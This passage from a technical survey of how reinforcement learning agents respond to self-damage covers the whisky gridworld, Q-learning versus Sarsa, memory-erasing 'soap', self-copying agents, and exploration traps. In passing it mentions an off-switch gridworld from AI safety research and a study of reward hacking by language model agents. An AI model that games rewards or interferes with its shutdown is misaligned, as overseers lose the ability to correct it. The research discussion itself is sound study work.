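In an ordinary decision process, this is simply π(a | s), and intended and executed actions are the same. In the flask grid, they are the same until the agent drinks. From then on,

P_A(a | π, s) = 0.1 · π(a | s) + 0.9 · ¼

which gives a drunk agent the same 0.325 chance as before of moving where it wants to. Langlois and Everitt call the policy that the agent specifies the virtual policy and the resulting pattern of executed actions the empirical policy.

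The function may depend on the whole policy, not only on what the policy prescribes in the present state. The model can therefore cover a network that engineers compress to fit on cheaper hardware, where rounding one weight can change behavior in many states at once. It also covers defective motors, physical damage and exploration noise. Exploration noise will matter below, because how Q-learning treats its own exploration explains much of its behavior after damage.

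### Four ways to learn

Three of the four learning rules in the paper keep a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. Suppose the agent is in state s, action b takes place, the reward is r and the next state is s′. All three rules then update the entry for the executed action b:

Q(s, b) ← Q(s, b) + (1/N) · [ r + γ·X − Q(s, b) ]

N is the number of times b has taken place in s, so the entry is a kind of running average. The rules differ only in X, their estimate of what the next state is worth:

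- Q-learning: X = max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), the highest entry for the next state.
- Virtual Sarsa: X = Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the policy's intentions in s′.
- Empirical Sarsa: X = Q(s′, b′), where b′ is the action that actually takes place in s′.

Sarsa is named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. In an ordinary decision process, Sarsa has only one version because the last action in the sequence is both the one the agent intended and the one it executed.

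Direct reward maximization needs no table. It tries out whole policies and looks for the one with the highest average return:

π = argmax over π of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π ]

Evolution strategies work this way. They run many slightly different policies, keep what scores well and vary it again.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the optimal action values of the underlying decision process, the one in which nothing ever interferes with an action. It does so although all of its training takes place under interference. At the point where learning stops, the entries satisfy

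Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

and P_A appears nowhere in this equation. The damage affects how often each entry gets an update, but not the average of the numbers that go into it. Virtual Sarsa has the same limit, provided its policy gradually settles on the action with the highest entry, because the intended next action is then the one that Q-learning's maximum would pick.

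In empirical Sarsa, an action's value is the true expected return if that action takes place now and the damaged agent carries on from there. The algorithm converges to a solution of its equations when one exists, but sometimes none does. The paper's counterexample has one decision state with three actions. Action 1 is worth 2 points, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 point and returns to the same state. If the policy chooses action 3 with probability 1, the environment substitutes action 2. While that probability is below 1, action 3 is worth more than 2 and looks best. Once it reaches 1, the value of action 3 falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and action 1 looks best, so no policy is stable.

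Direct reward maximization takes self-damage into account almost by definition. It ranks policies by the return they actually produce, so the policy it ranks highest is the best one for an agent that can be damaged.

These results require that every action take place in every state infinitely often. Q-learning therefore ignores the damage even after unlimited experience of it, which rules out an exploration failure. The requirement is harder to meet than usual because damage can stop an action from ever taking place. A robot whose left motor has failed gathers no further data on turning left, however much it explores. The proofs also cover only tabular learners, not neural networks, which generalize what they learn in one state to others.

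Leike and colleagues saw a similar split among their neural-network agents in the original whisky grid, and suspected that it came from the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. An on-policy rule evaluates the policy that gathers the data, while an off-policy rule evaluates some other policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy but ignores the damage as completely as Q-learning does. Whether a rule takes the damage into account depends on whether its update uses the next action the agent actually executes.

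*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) links this work to the planners of 2016. It renames realistic agents "TI-considering" (TI for time-inconsistency). It suggests that some variants of Sarsa naturally belong with them, and Q-learning with the agents that ignore time-inconsistency. The parallel is good but incomplete, because the older model replaces the policy itself, while the newer one only interferes with the policy's output.

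Langlois and Everitt also use causal diagrams to classify what each objective gives an agent reason to do. *Discovering Agents* (2022) casts doubt on this method, arguing that two readings of the same diagram can support opposite conclusions, and names their paper among the method's applications. This objection doesn't affect the convergence proofs, which don't depend on the diagrams.

### The flask in numbers

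An example calculation shows how the rules differ. The flask is worth 5 points and the goal 50, each step subtracts 1 point, and there is no discounting. The goal is 4 steps away if the agent goes through the flask, which is on the second cell, and 6 steps away if it goes around.

Q-learning builds up its estimates from the goal backward. When a drunk agent next to the goal steps onto it, by intention or by luck, the learner enters 50 − 1 = 49 under "move toward the goal". When the agent stumbles backward instead, the result goes under "move backward" and doesn't change the 49. One cell further away, moving toward the goal is worth 49 − 1 = 48, because the highest entry in the next state is 49. Stepping onto the flask is worth 5 − 1 + 48 = 52, and the first step toward the flask is worth 51. The way around is worth 50 − 6 = 44, so the agent drinks.

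A rule that counts executed actions values the route through the flask differently. If the route takes N steps in all, including stumbles, it is worth 55 − N. Walking around is worth 44, so the agent avoids the flask once N exceeds 11. At a net progress of 0.1 cells per step, the last two cells take about 20 steps, which makes N about 22 and the route worth about 33. Empirical Sarsa and direct reward maximization both arrive at this value, so their agents walk around.

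Q-learning predicts 51 points per round, but its agent collects about 33. Learning doesn't correct the gap because the update never compares these two numbers. Each update compares one table entry with one reward plus the highest entry for the next state, and those differences average to zero. Every entry correctly gives the value of taking an action and then acting in the best possible way, but this agent can no longer carry out those later actions.

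Q-learning ignores stumbles because an agent's random moves during training are deliberate, and its designers usually mean to switch them off later. A cliff path that is dangerous only because of those moves shouldn't be valued poorly forever, and taking the highest entry keeps them out of the estimate. But the rule treats randomness that the whisky has made permanent the same way as randomness that will stop when training ends.

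### Tests in a smaller whisky grid

Langlois and Everitt tested the predictions in a version of the whisky grid only four cells wide and two high. The learner receives one number that encodes both its position and whether it has drunk the whisky. The three table-based learners explored at a rate of 0.1, with the same discounting and round length as the original grid.

Stumbling does little harm on so small a grid, so they made the whisky more harmful. After a drink, a random move still replaces the intended one 90 percent of the time, as in the original, but the random move is left or down with probability 0.4 each and right or up with probability 0.1 each. A drunk agent that tries to go right moves right with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 and left with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so on average it drifts away from the gold.

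Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to go to the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to avoid it. The main text reports 100 million training steps and 15 runs per algorithm, but the appendix reports 10 million steps and 10 runs. Whichever figures are correct, each algorithm's final policies agreed across all runs, so the pattern was not due to chance.

The experiment confirms the theorems in a setting that nearly meets their conditions. It is less informative about ordinary damage, because the whisky's effect is so severe that an agent trained with any rule that responds to it at all should refuse to drink. The experiment also has no external hazard for comparison.

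Another experiment reveals a weakness in empirical Sarsa. The agent chooses among three levers, worth 1, 0 and −1 points, and each round lasts a single step. The more probability the policy gives a lever, the less likely the machinery is to move it. In 100 runs per algorithm, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa learned to put all their probability on the best lever, so they almost never got it and averaged −0.46 points. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst lever and averaged 0.55.

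Empirical Sarsa fails here because it accounts for interference with later actions but not with the present one. The good lever yields 1 point whenever it moves, so Empirical Sarsa favors that lever and never learns that choosing it keeps it from moving. A learning rule can evidently teach an agent to avoid damage without teaching it to cope with damage. For example, Empirical Sarsa would keep a robot away from places where its wires might get crossed, but if they were already crossed, it would not teach the robot to steer left in order to go right.

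| Learning rule | Next action in the update | Value of the flask route | Small whisky grid | Inverted levers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Highest entry in the table | 51 | Drinks | −0.46 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Intended | 51 | Drinks | −0.46 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Executed | 55 − N | Avoids | −0.46 |
| Direct reward maximization | None; scores whole policies | 55 − N | Avoids | 0.55 |

The lever experiment also included REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that works without a table of values and raises the probability of actions that led to high returns. It chose the two better levers about equally often and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt report that it behaves differently from all the other rules, and they leave a precise account of its behavior to future work. Their theorems therefore give little guidance about agents trained with policy gradients.

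### Recording the intended action

So far, the learner has recorded executed actions. Langlois and Everitt remark that if it recorded the action before the modification, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would learn to avoid the whisky. This changes only the action recorded at each step, not the environment or the learning rule.

To see why this works, let f(b | s, a) be the probability that b takes place when the agent intends a in state s. A learner that records its intentions faces a decision process with the transition probabilities

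P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ over b of f(b | s, a) · P_S(s′ | s, b)

and with rewards averaged in the same way. The damage is now an ordinary fact about the environment. When a drunk agent next to the gold intends to step onto it and stumbles backward, the stumble goes under "move toward the goal" and lowers that entry. In the illustrative grid, the route through the flask drops from 51 to about 33, and Q-learning walks around.

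This is the same boundary swap. Wyeth's theorem about AIXI sums over executed actions in the same way, but over whole histories instead of single steps. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses the formula to describe how a decision process changes when software replaces some of an agent's actions.

The swap works because it changes the learner's data. This does not conflict with Jiang's finding that many algorithms do not depend on where one draws the agent-environment boundary, because in Jiang's setting the learner receives the same numbers under either description and only the analysis changes. Redescribing the whisky as part of the environment would likewise make no difference if the learner kept recording executed actions.

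According to Langlois and Everitt, however, this method requires the interference to depend only on what the policy prescribes in the current state. A compressed network violates this condition because its action in one state can depend on weights that mainly serve other states, which a table of intended actions for single states cannot capture. Even the inverted levers fit the method imperfectly, since the interference there depends on the policy's probabilities and not on a single intended action. A learner that recorded its intentions and always committed to one lever could earn about 0.46 by choosing the worst lever, less than the 0.55 that the evolution strategy earned by mixing levers.

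The swap also requires that the policy's original intention still be there to record. In the modified-action model, the policy always survives, and the damage occurs between the policy and the world. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, an Alignment Forum summary with the same title as the paper, concludes from this that the model makes the agent more embedded, but not fully. If the whisky scrambled the policy's weights or erased the table, the record would contain only the scrambled policy's intentions, which would match its executed actions.

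Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went to the other extreme in 2012 with a model in which the agent is just a set of bits on the tape of the computer that runs its environment, so any part of the agent can change. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but questions whether we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

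### A blind spot or misassigned credit?

Q-learning's failure can reasonably be called an error of credit assignment, because each lost point counts against a stumble and never against the drink. Remedies for delayed consequences also help. If the learner credited the drink with the rewards it collected over the next 20 steps, and used an estimate from the table only for what came after, most of the stumbling would count against the drink. A penalty given at the moment of drinking would also count against it, and Q-learning would learn from that penalty immediately.

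But delay is not the cause. Even if the flask is next to the goal, so that the harm begins on the next move, Q-learning still values the drunk state at 49. In the matching example with a patch of ice, described earlier, the slipping happens outside the agent, so the learner records the move it sent out and not the direction in which it slid. With the same delay and the same amount of data, the same rule learns to avoid the ice, and more experience would not close the gap between the two cases.

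Q-learning with a record of executed actions therefore has a Cartesian blind spot, and misassigned credit causes it. A Cartesian blind spot and a failure of credit assignment are competing diagnoses only if the latter means trouble with delay or missing information. Here the learner misassigns credit because its rule assumes that the agent is undamaged.

Unlike AIXI, Q-learning is an algorithm that people run, and the failure appeared when they ran it, so it isn't an artifact of the formalism. A defender of the formal-artifact view could object that the designers applied the rule to a problem it was never meant for. That objection is partly fair, since Langlois and Everitt themselves stress that efficient learning algorithms make assumptions about the world, and that the resulting policies fit those assumptions rather than the world.

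It does suggest that the failure is easy to repair, at least for damage to an agent's ability to act. Whether a given machine is vulnerable depends on what it records as its action. If a robot's software stores the commands it sends to the wheels, a bent axle will show up in the data much like a slippery floor, and Q-learning can learn to avoid whatever bends axles. If the software instead stores the motion measured by sensors on the wheels as the action, the same robot, with the same learning rule, may keep bending its axles.

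## Experiments in which the environment alters the agent

The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa apply to agents that use value tables and have unlimited experience. Only experiments can show whether a neural network fails in the same way after limited training, and what happens when the damage is permanent or reaches the agent's memory. The main experiments, from 2017 to 2022, use old algorithms but are still useful because each changes only one part of the situation.

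### Rainbow and the whisky

Leike and colleagues ran the whisky grid with Rainbow, an algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network and several later improvements. The network was small, with two hidden layers of 100 units. In their published code, the flask lies next to the starting cell, on the straight line to the gold. As in the earlier worked example, the gold is four steps away through the flask and six around it, so walking around earns 44 points, and drinking would earn 51 if the agent stayed sober. After a drink, the top wall of the grid turns into a row of flasks, so the agent can observe that it is drunk.

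Rainbow learned to drink when trained with the Q-learning update, and to walk around the drink when trained with the Sarsa update. Training lasted 1 million steps, with 20 random seeds.

Too little experience cannot explain the difference. The exploration rate before drinking is 0.2, and one in four random first moves lands on the flask, so even an agent whose policy is to avoid the flask drinks on its first move in 5 percent of rounds, or thousands of times over a million steps. Network size cannot explain the difference either, because the Sarsa version used the same network.

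A remark about the training settings says more about the cause. Rainbow normally uses multi-step returns, which means that each update includes several rewards in a row before it falls back on an estimate:

One step: r₁ + γ · max Q(s₁)

Three steps: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ · max Q(s₃)

Leike and colleagues switched this feature off because an agent with three-step returns quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Suppose there is no discounting and the network's estimate for the flask cell is 47, since the gold is three sober steps away. The one-step update then gives drinking a value of 4 + 47 = 51. The three-step update also includes two moves that the agent makes while drunk. If those moves cancel out, the agent is back on the flask cell and the update gives 4 − 1 − 1 + 47 = 49. The values of the other cells fall in the same way for a drunk agent, so the 47 falls too, which lowers the value of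 drinking further.

So the agent's failure depends on how much of its own drunken behavior each update includes. Including two more steps corrected the failure, although it gave the agent no new information about itself or new way to represent itself. This fits the proofs' diagnosis that Q-learning goes wrong because it assumes the agent will take the best possible action at the next step.

The remark also weakens the case that this failure is a practical obstacle. Leike and colleagues had to remove a standard part of Rainbow, its three-step returns, to produce the failure, and an engineer who used the complete algorithm would probably never have seen it. But three-step returns only help with damage that shows up within a few moves. If the whisky took ten steps to work, the two extra moves they include would still come before it had any effect.

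The evidence has several weaknesses. The whisky results appear only as a curve, and the remark about three-step returns comes without data. Leike and colleagues dropped the worst quarter of their runs because A2C, another algorithm in the study, was unstable, but A2C was not run on the whisky grid. They also had no external hazard for comparison.

### A switch in the code

The published code could have been used for a comparison, because it can put the drunken randomness on either side of the agent-environment boundary. When a person plays the grid from a keyboard, the environment replaces their moves at random after a drink. When a program plays, the environment carries out every move it receives, and according to a comment in the code, the agent's own action selection is responsible for applying the new exploration rate. A learning program therefore records the executed action.

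Turning on the human setting would be enough to produce a boundary swap if the program records the moves it submits. Langlois and Everitt's result implies that even Q-learning should then walk around, but Leike and colleagues do not report trying this. They encountered the same issue in another grid, where an off switch can override the agent's move. Rainbow is indifferent to the switch only if it records the move that took place, and they had to modify their software to make it do so.

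The setting can also mislead later users, because anyone who connects a new agent and overlooks the comment gets a flask that has no effect. This probably happened in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which reports an average of 47.87 points for one language model, more than the 44 that an agent can earn without drinking. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, also tested language models but did randomize their moves. Neither paper repeats the comparison of Q-learning with Sarsa, so Langlois and Everitt's smaller grid remains its closest replication.

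### Whisky that never wears off

In the 2017 grid, the agent is sober again at the start of every round. Miles's 2021 master's thesis, *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, removed this reset. In its model, an agent consists of sensors, actions and a learning program, and the environment can change, add or delete any of them.

The agent lives on a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten randomly placed walls, and sees only the four cells next to it. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, the only reward, and returns the agent to its starting cell. One cell contains whisky, which sets the exploration rate to 0.9 for the rest of the run. Over 20,000 steps, an ordinary Q-learner with a value table does badly, and Miles argues that it could not have avoided the whisky.

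This whisky carries no bonus, so the agent has no incentive to drink it. It steps on the cell while exploring, or because the cell lies on its way. After that, its moves are random, so its reward is low whatever its table contains. An agent that understood its own condition perfectly would do just as badly. The result therefore demonstrates a trap but isn't evidence of a blind spot.

In the next experiment, Miles added a cell with "java" (coffee), which sets the exploration rate back to 0.05. The Q-learner now earned much more. Miles reports that it learned to drink the java and avoid the whisky, and explains that the whisky had left the value table intact.

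The second half of that explanation is sound, but the claim about learning is doubtful. Both drinks change only the exploration rate, and Q-learning's update doesn't depend on that rate, so it should not teach the agent to seek java or avoid whisky. A simpler explanation for the higher reward is that a drunk agent wanders all over the grid and soon finds the java by chance, while a sober agent mostly walks straight to the goal and rarely meets the whisky unless it is on the route. The agent would then spend most of its time sober without preferring either drink. Counting how often it made a detour to reach the java would show whether it had learned to seek it, but the thesis plots only total reward.

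Even on this more cautious reading, the java experiment shows that the agent did badly with permanent whisky because it could not recover, and that being drunk for a while did not destroy what it had learned about the route.

### Soap

Miles then added "soap", a cell that erases the agent's value table. The Q-learner did badly again, although soap is milder than permanent whisky in that the agent can still move as it likes and can relearn the route from scratch.

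The agent cannot learn that the soap was harmful. Stepping on the soap earns 0 points, and all the entries for the next state are now 0 too, so the first update after the wash records a value of 0 for the step. If the agent later learns to reach the goal, it may step on the soap again, which would erase the whole table, including that knowledge and any warning it had stored.

The experiments therefore separate two obstacles to learning from damage. After permanent whisky, the agent still has its evidence but no chance to use it. Soap destroys the evidence itself, so the agent has nothing to learn from even though it still has the chance. Wyeth's theorem about AIXI does not cover the kind of damage that soap does.

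Failing to avoid soap is not a clear case of a Cartesian blind spot either, because the agent keeps no experience to learn from. Even an agent with an excellent model of itself would lose that model when it touched the soap. To avoid soap after touching it, an agent needs a record that the soap can't erase, such as a log on another computer.

It is also hard to find an external hazard that matches soap. A cell that rearranged all the walls would make the old table just as useless, but the agent would keep its entry for that cell and could learn to avoid it, whereas soap destroys that evidence.

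### Letting a copy drink first

Miles also built an agent that keeps its evidence safe by testing changes on a copy of itself. It is a Q-learner with an additional routine:

1. When a neighboring cell would modify the agent in a way it has not yet tested, it creates a copy that undergoes the modification. The copy runs plain Q-learning and cannot make further copies.
2. The agent stands still for a fixed period, 1,000 steps in the published pseudocode, and records the copy's rewards.
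3. It deletes the copy and compares the copy's average reward with its own earlier average.
4. If the copy did better, the agent accepts the modification. Otherwise it stays away from that cell.

This agent usually avoided the whisky and the soap. It also accepted useful changes, such as a lower exploration rate and longer "legs" that moved it two cells at a time. The agent can watch what whisky does to the copy, and its program has the built-in assumption that the same would happen to the agent, so it never has to learn how whisky affects it.

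However, the comparison with the ordinary Q-learner is unfair. The copying agent has five extra sensors. Four detect whether a neighboring cell would modify the agent, and the fifth measures the copy's reward. It also has five extra actions for making and deleting copies. Its program keeps all modifying cells out of reach of the Q-learning routine, so the agent avoids them by default. Miles considers whether this writes the desired behavior into the agent, and answers that the agent is not told what the whisky does. According to Miles, an ordinary Q-learner with the same sensors and actions would create and delete copies at random and still walk onto the whisky.

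That is probably true, but a better control would be a Q-learner that has the four warning sensors and never enters a flagged cell. It would avoid the whisky and the soap without making copies or losing 1,000 steps to each test. Copying would be worthwhile only where some of the modifications are useful.

In one run, the copying agent drank the whisky anyway because the drunk copy had, by chance, earned a higher average reward than the agent had before the test. When a reward is as rare as reaching a distant goal, a 1,000-step test can easily give the wrong answer. The cause was a small sample, but to an observer this agent would look like one that doesn't understand what whisky does. A longer test would reduce such errors, although no fixed period is long enough for every kind of harm. Miles gives the example of a bomb that takes a million steps to go off.

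The short test also led to the opposite mistake. The agent kept refusing a "camera" that would have let it see several cells in every direction, because the extra detail made the value table too large to learn within the test period. Miles concedes that copying would fail against soap that also erased other agents' memories, because the observer would lose its record too.

### Sorting files

A second task is closer to the situation of a program on a real computer. The agent moves along a row of files and earns points by sorting their contents, while a simulated user keeps adding, changing and deleting files. Three of the files are programs. One gives the agent a more efficient sorting method, another removes all its sorting methods, and the last erases its value table. Miles compared three agents over 500,000 steps:

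- A Q-learner that could not run programs did reasonably well by moving back and forth at random and sorting what it found.
- A Q-learner that could run programs ran the one that removed its sorting methods, and earned nothing from then on.
- The copying agent ran the program with the better sorting method and avoided the two harmful ones.

The second Q-learner had the information it needed, because its sensors reported a code that identified each program. But after its first mistake it could no longer sort, so it had no second round in which to use what it had learned. This is a trap, like permanent whisky. The agent that could not run programs is the kind of control that the grid experiments lacked, and it did well simply because it could not reach the hazard.

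The thesis plots its results as individual runs, without averages or measures of error. This matters little for the main pattern, because the differences between agents are large, but readers could not identify small effects from such plots.

### Rewards that depend on what the agent would do

In the whisky and soap examples, the outcome depends on the agent's own makeup and the agent is harmed. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) studied that dependence without the harm in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. Their "extended environments" can run a copy of the agent to find out what it would do in another situation, then base the reward on the result.

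In an environment called Tempting Button, the agent sees a button on a quarter of its turns. Pushing it earns 1 point and not pushing it costs 1 point. On the other turns there is no button, and the agent's action makes no difference. The environment instead checks whether the agent would have pushed a button if there had been one. It subtracts 1 point if so and adds 1 point if not. For an agent that pushes with probability p, the average reward per turn is

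0.25 · (p − (1 − p)) + 0.75 · ((1 − p) − p) = 0.5 − p

The best policy is never to push, although each push brings an immediate gain. Alexander and colleagues tested four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each: a table-based Q-learner; DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning; and two policy-gradient methods, A2C and PPO. All four scored below 0, so they did worse than an agent that chose at random whether to push, which would have scored 0. Subtracting each score from 0.5 gives a rough estimate of how often the agent pushed. By this estimate, PPO pushed about 74 percent of the time, and the others between 95 and almost 100 percent.

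The reason is how these algorithms assign credit. Pushing the button leads to a higher reward than not pushing it, and on turns without a button every action leads to the same reward, so the data never links the loss to pushing. Alexander and colleagues conclude that an agent would have to work out what it would do if there were a button.

The evolution strategies in Langlois and Everitt's experiments compare whole policies, so in Tempting Button they should learn that never pushing the button earns more reward, even without any representation of the agent. Failure in this environment is therefore evidence about how an algorithm assigns credit, and only weak evidence about whether it has a model of itself.

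The scores on the full library of 25 environments support this interpretation. Alexander and colleagues ran each agent on every environment and on a version of it with all rewards reversed, so that an agent that ignores its environment scores 0. The highest possible score is 1.

| Agent | Tempting Button | Whole library | Library, with "reality check" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | not given | 0.00 | 0.00 |
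| Simple | not given | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Q-learning | −0.45 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | −0.47 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | −0.50 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The agent that scored best, "Simple", takes the first action that has never led to a punishment for the current observation. It is clearly not self-reflective, and Alexander and colleagues attribute its success to the library's lack of sophistication. They also caution against ranking the other algorithms by these scores, because they tested each with essentially one set of parameters.

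The "reality check" in the last column modifies an agent to compare its recorded actions with those it would have chosen. If they differ, the agent repeats one fixed action from then on. In ordinary environments the actions never differ, so the agent behaves exactly as it would without the check. In an extended environment, the copy of the agent often faces a history the real agent could not have produced, so it repeats the fixed action.

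One environment, for example, rewards the agent for acting as it would have if all its past rewards had been 0. A Q-learner's actions depend on its rewards, so the altered history soon contains an action that the copy would not have taken. From then on, the copy repeats its first action and the environment rewards only that action, which any learner can discover. The modification raised the scores of all four standard algorithms by making the copy more predictable, not by teaching the agent anything about itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues said that the modification seems to increase self-reflection. In a later version, they make the more modest claim that it seems to improve performance in a certain type of extended environment.

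Avoiding self-damage and doing well in extended environments are different abilities. A Sarsa agent can learn to avoid whisky because the stumbling comes after the drink and enters its data, but it should still push the button because nothing bad follows from any particular push. The environment that comes closest to the agent's machinery rewards the agent for acting as if its learning rate were half as high, but even this environment alters only a copy of the agent. None of these scores measures whether an agent would look after its own hardware.

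### From small grids to large trained agents

Leike and colleagues describe their grids as minimal safety checks. They argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. The argument is reasonable if the algorithm in the grid is the one that people would use. In the whisky grid, however, success depended on whether the update covered one step or three, so a failure there is weak evidence about a system with different settings. Inferring safety from success in a grid is weaker still, and they write that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

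Small grid environments are good for finding the causes of failures. The experimenter knows the best possible score, can damage the agent thousands of times without any real loss, and can change one line of the learning rule while keeping everything else the same. It would be very hard to show that a single term in the update caused a large model's failure.

The algorithms in these experiments also differ from those that developers use to train large language models, which rely heavily on policy gradients. The 2017 study excluded A2C, its only policy-gradient method, from the whisky experiment because the whisky raises an exploration rate that A2C does not have. Letting the environment randomize the moves would have solved this problem. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models of up to 14 billion parameters with a policy-gradient method on four of the 2017 grids, but not on the whisky grid.

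The damage in a grid is also always of the same kind. A network that has encountered the same flask thousands of times only needs to learn that one cell is bad, and could do so without learning anything about drunkenness. Moving the flask would test whether the network had memorized the cell. Replacing the flask with an unfamiliar object that also made moves random would test whether the network could recognize the same damage from a different source. An agent on a real computer may be able to delete its own memory only once, so it would have to recognize the danger from experience with other things.

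## When the agent has never tried the harmful action

An agent that can delete its own memory only once has no data on what the deletion does until it is too late to use them. Suppose the command wipes the agent's memory in one possible world and empties a temporary folder in another. If everything the agent has observed fits both worlds equally well, it has to act the same way in both, however it represents itself. Even a complete diagram of its own hardware would not help unless it also showed what the command does. This ignorance is not a Cartesian blind spot, because an agent need not be mistaken about itself to lack information about what a command does.

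Agents usually start with some knowledge. One that has read the manual has evidence about the deletion without having tried it, so the question is whether it can generalize from that evidence. But if an agent learns only from its own attempts, any diagnosis has to begin by counting the attempts that caused the damage, and often there are none.

### How quickly coverage fails

Suppose an agent reaches the harm only by making 20 particular choices in a row, each between two actions. An agent that chooses at random does this with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million rounds. It has a 1 percent chance of reaching the harm at least once in 10,000 rounds, and a 39 percent chance of never reaching it in a million. An agent that mostly follows its current estimates can take far longer. If those estimates favor the other action at every step and the agent makes 10 percent of its moves at random,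 it picks the action that leads toward the harm with probability 0.05 each time and completes the sequence about once in 10²⁶ rounds. The harm can still happen later, for example when a new task leads that way.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a diagnostic task called Deep Sea, built around this arithmetic. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Going right at every step earns 1 point at the end. Each move to the right loses 0.01/N points, so the small rewards favour going left, away from the large one. Which of the two actions means "right" varies from cell to cell, so the agent can't succeed by repeating one action. The task is otherwise easy, because the agent always sees its position and nothing happens by chance.

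Osband and colleagues ran three agents on grids of size 10 to 50 for 10,000 rounds each. DQN and A2C failed on the larger grids, and only Bootstrapped DQN scaled well. Bootstrapped DQN trains several networks on different random samples of its experience and lets one of them decide for a whole round, which produces long runs of consistent choices. But Vashishtha (2026) points out in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* that if none of the networks has been trained on a reward, their estimates for unvisited places tend to agree, and the agent loses its reason to go there.

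Vashishtha's DP-DQN mixes invented experiences with real ones, gives all of them random weights and trains a single network on the mixture. The invented experiences matter most where real ones are missing, so the estimates stay uncertain there. DP-DQN solves Deep Sea up to N = 50, where random play would need about 10¹⁵ rounds, and the number of rounds it needs grows only as about N^1.45. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) reports another method that matches or beats posterior sampling on the table-based version. Posterior sampling is a strong standard method that randomly draws a plausible model of the environment and acts on it.

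An agent can find the hidden cell without learning from it. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) recorded whether agents found the reward separately from their final success rate, over 12,000 rounds per run. At depth 12, A2C found the reward in all 15 runs and ended with a success rate of 0.889. At depth 14, it found the reward in 12 of 15 runs but ended with a success rate of zero. A2C normally discards each experience after using it once, so a few lucky visits probably changed its policy too little to last. Luo also tested Disco103, a learning rule discovered by automated search. It found the reward at depth 12 in 11 of 15 runs, although random play should find it in about 14. A single recorded visit to a harmful state therefore doesn't rule out an exploration failure.

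Deep Sea rewards the agent for reaching a hidden cell. If reaching that cell permanently destroyed the agent instead, the best explorer would be destroyed first.

### Why no learner can avoid every trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one world, the agent gets 1 point for each step it takes action a, but taking action b traps it forever in a state where it gets no points. In a second world, the actions have the opposite effects. The agent does not know which world it is in.

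Theorists measure a learner by its regret, which is the best policy's total reward minus the learner's. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so its average loss per step goes to zero. Suppose the learner's first action is b with probability p. Its expected regret is then at least about p·T in the first world and (1 − p)·T in the second. These bounds add up to about T, so in one of the two worlds the regret is at least about T/2. A cleverer algorithm can't do better, because it has to choose the first action without data, and data collected afterward can't help.

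The argument doesn't depend on what the agent is or how it represents itself. The trap could be a burned-out motor or a door that locks from the outside. This supports the trial-and-error reply to the anvil argument, at least for the first anvil.

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some apply only to ergodic environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. Others assume that the environment resets after each round, as in the grids of Leike and colleagues. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to measure regret from whatever state the agent has reached. An agent that wrecked itself on the first day then counts as a success, because no later action could do any better. Kosoy observes that if guarantees of this kind cover enough environments, the algorithms that satisfy them eventually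 enter every trap they encounter. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes traps as a big open question both for standard theory and for a newer theory that allows hypotheses to describe the world only partly.

### Curiosity and incapacitation

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even a much more lenient standard is dangerous. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is, in any environment whose probabilities a program can compute. The proof has four steps:

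1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action n times and then gives it up for good.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but pays the maximum reward forever after try n + 1.
3. In that environment, giving up is far from optimal. The agent can't rule it out, so it must keep trying every course of action for as long as the opportunity recurs.
4. If one of these courses destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.01, that is less than 1 percent after 500 tries.

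The agent survives only if it eventually runs out of opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer even destroy itself has lost most of its power to act. The theorem assumes that there is no way to collect nearly maximal reward forever in the true environment, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

One of the three wondered as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he might be missing out by never checking. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, even if it had a perfectly accurate idea of what its body was.

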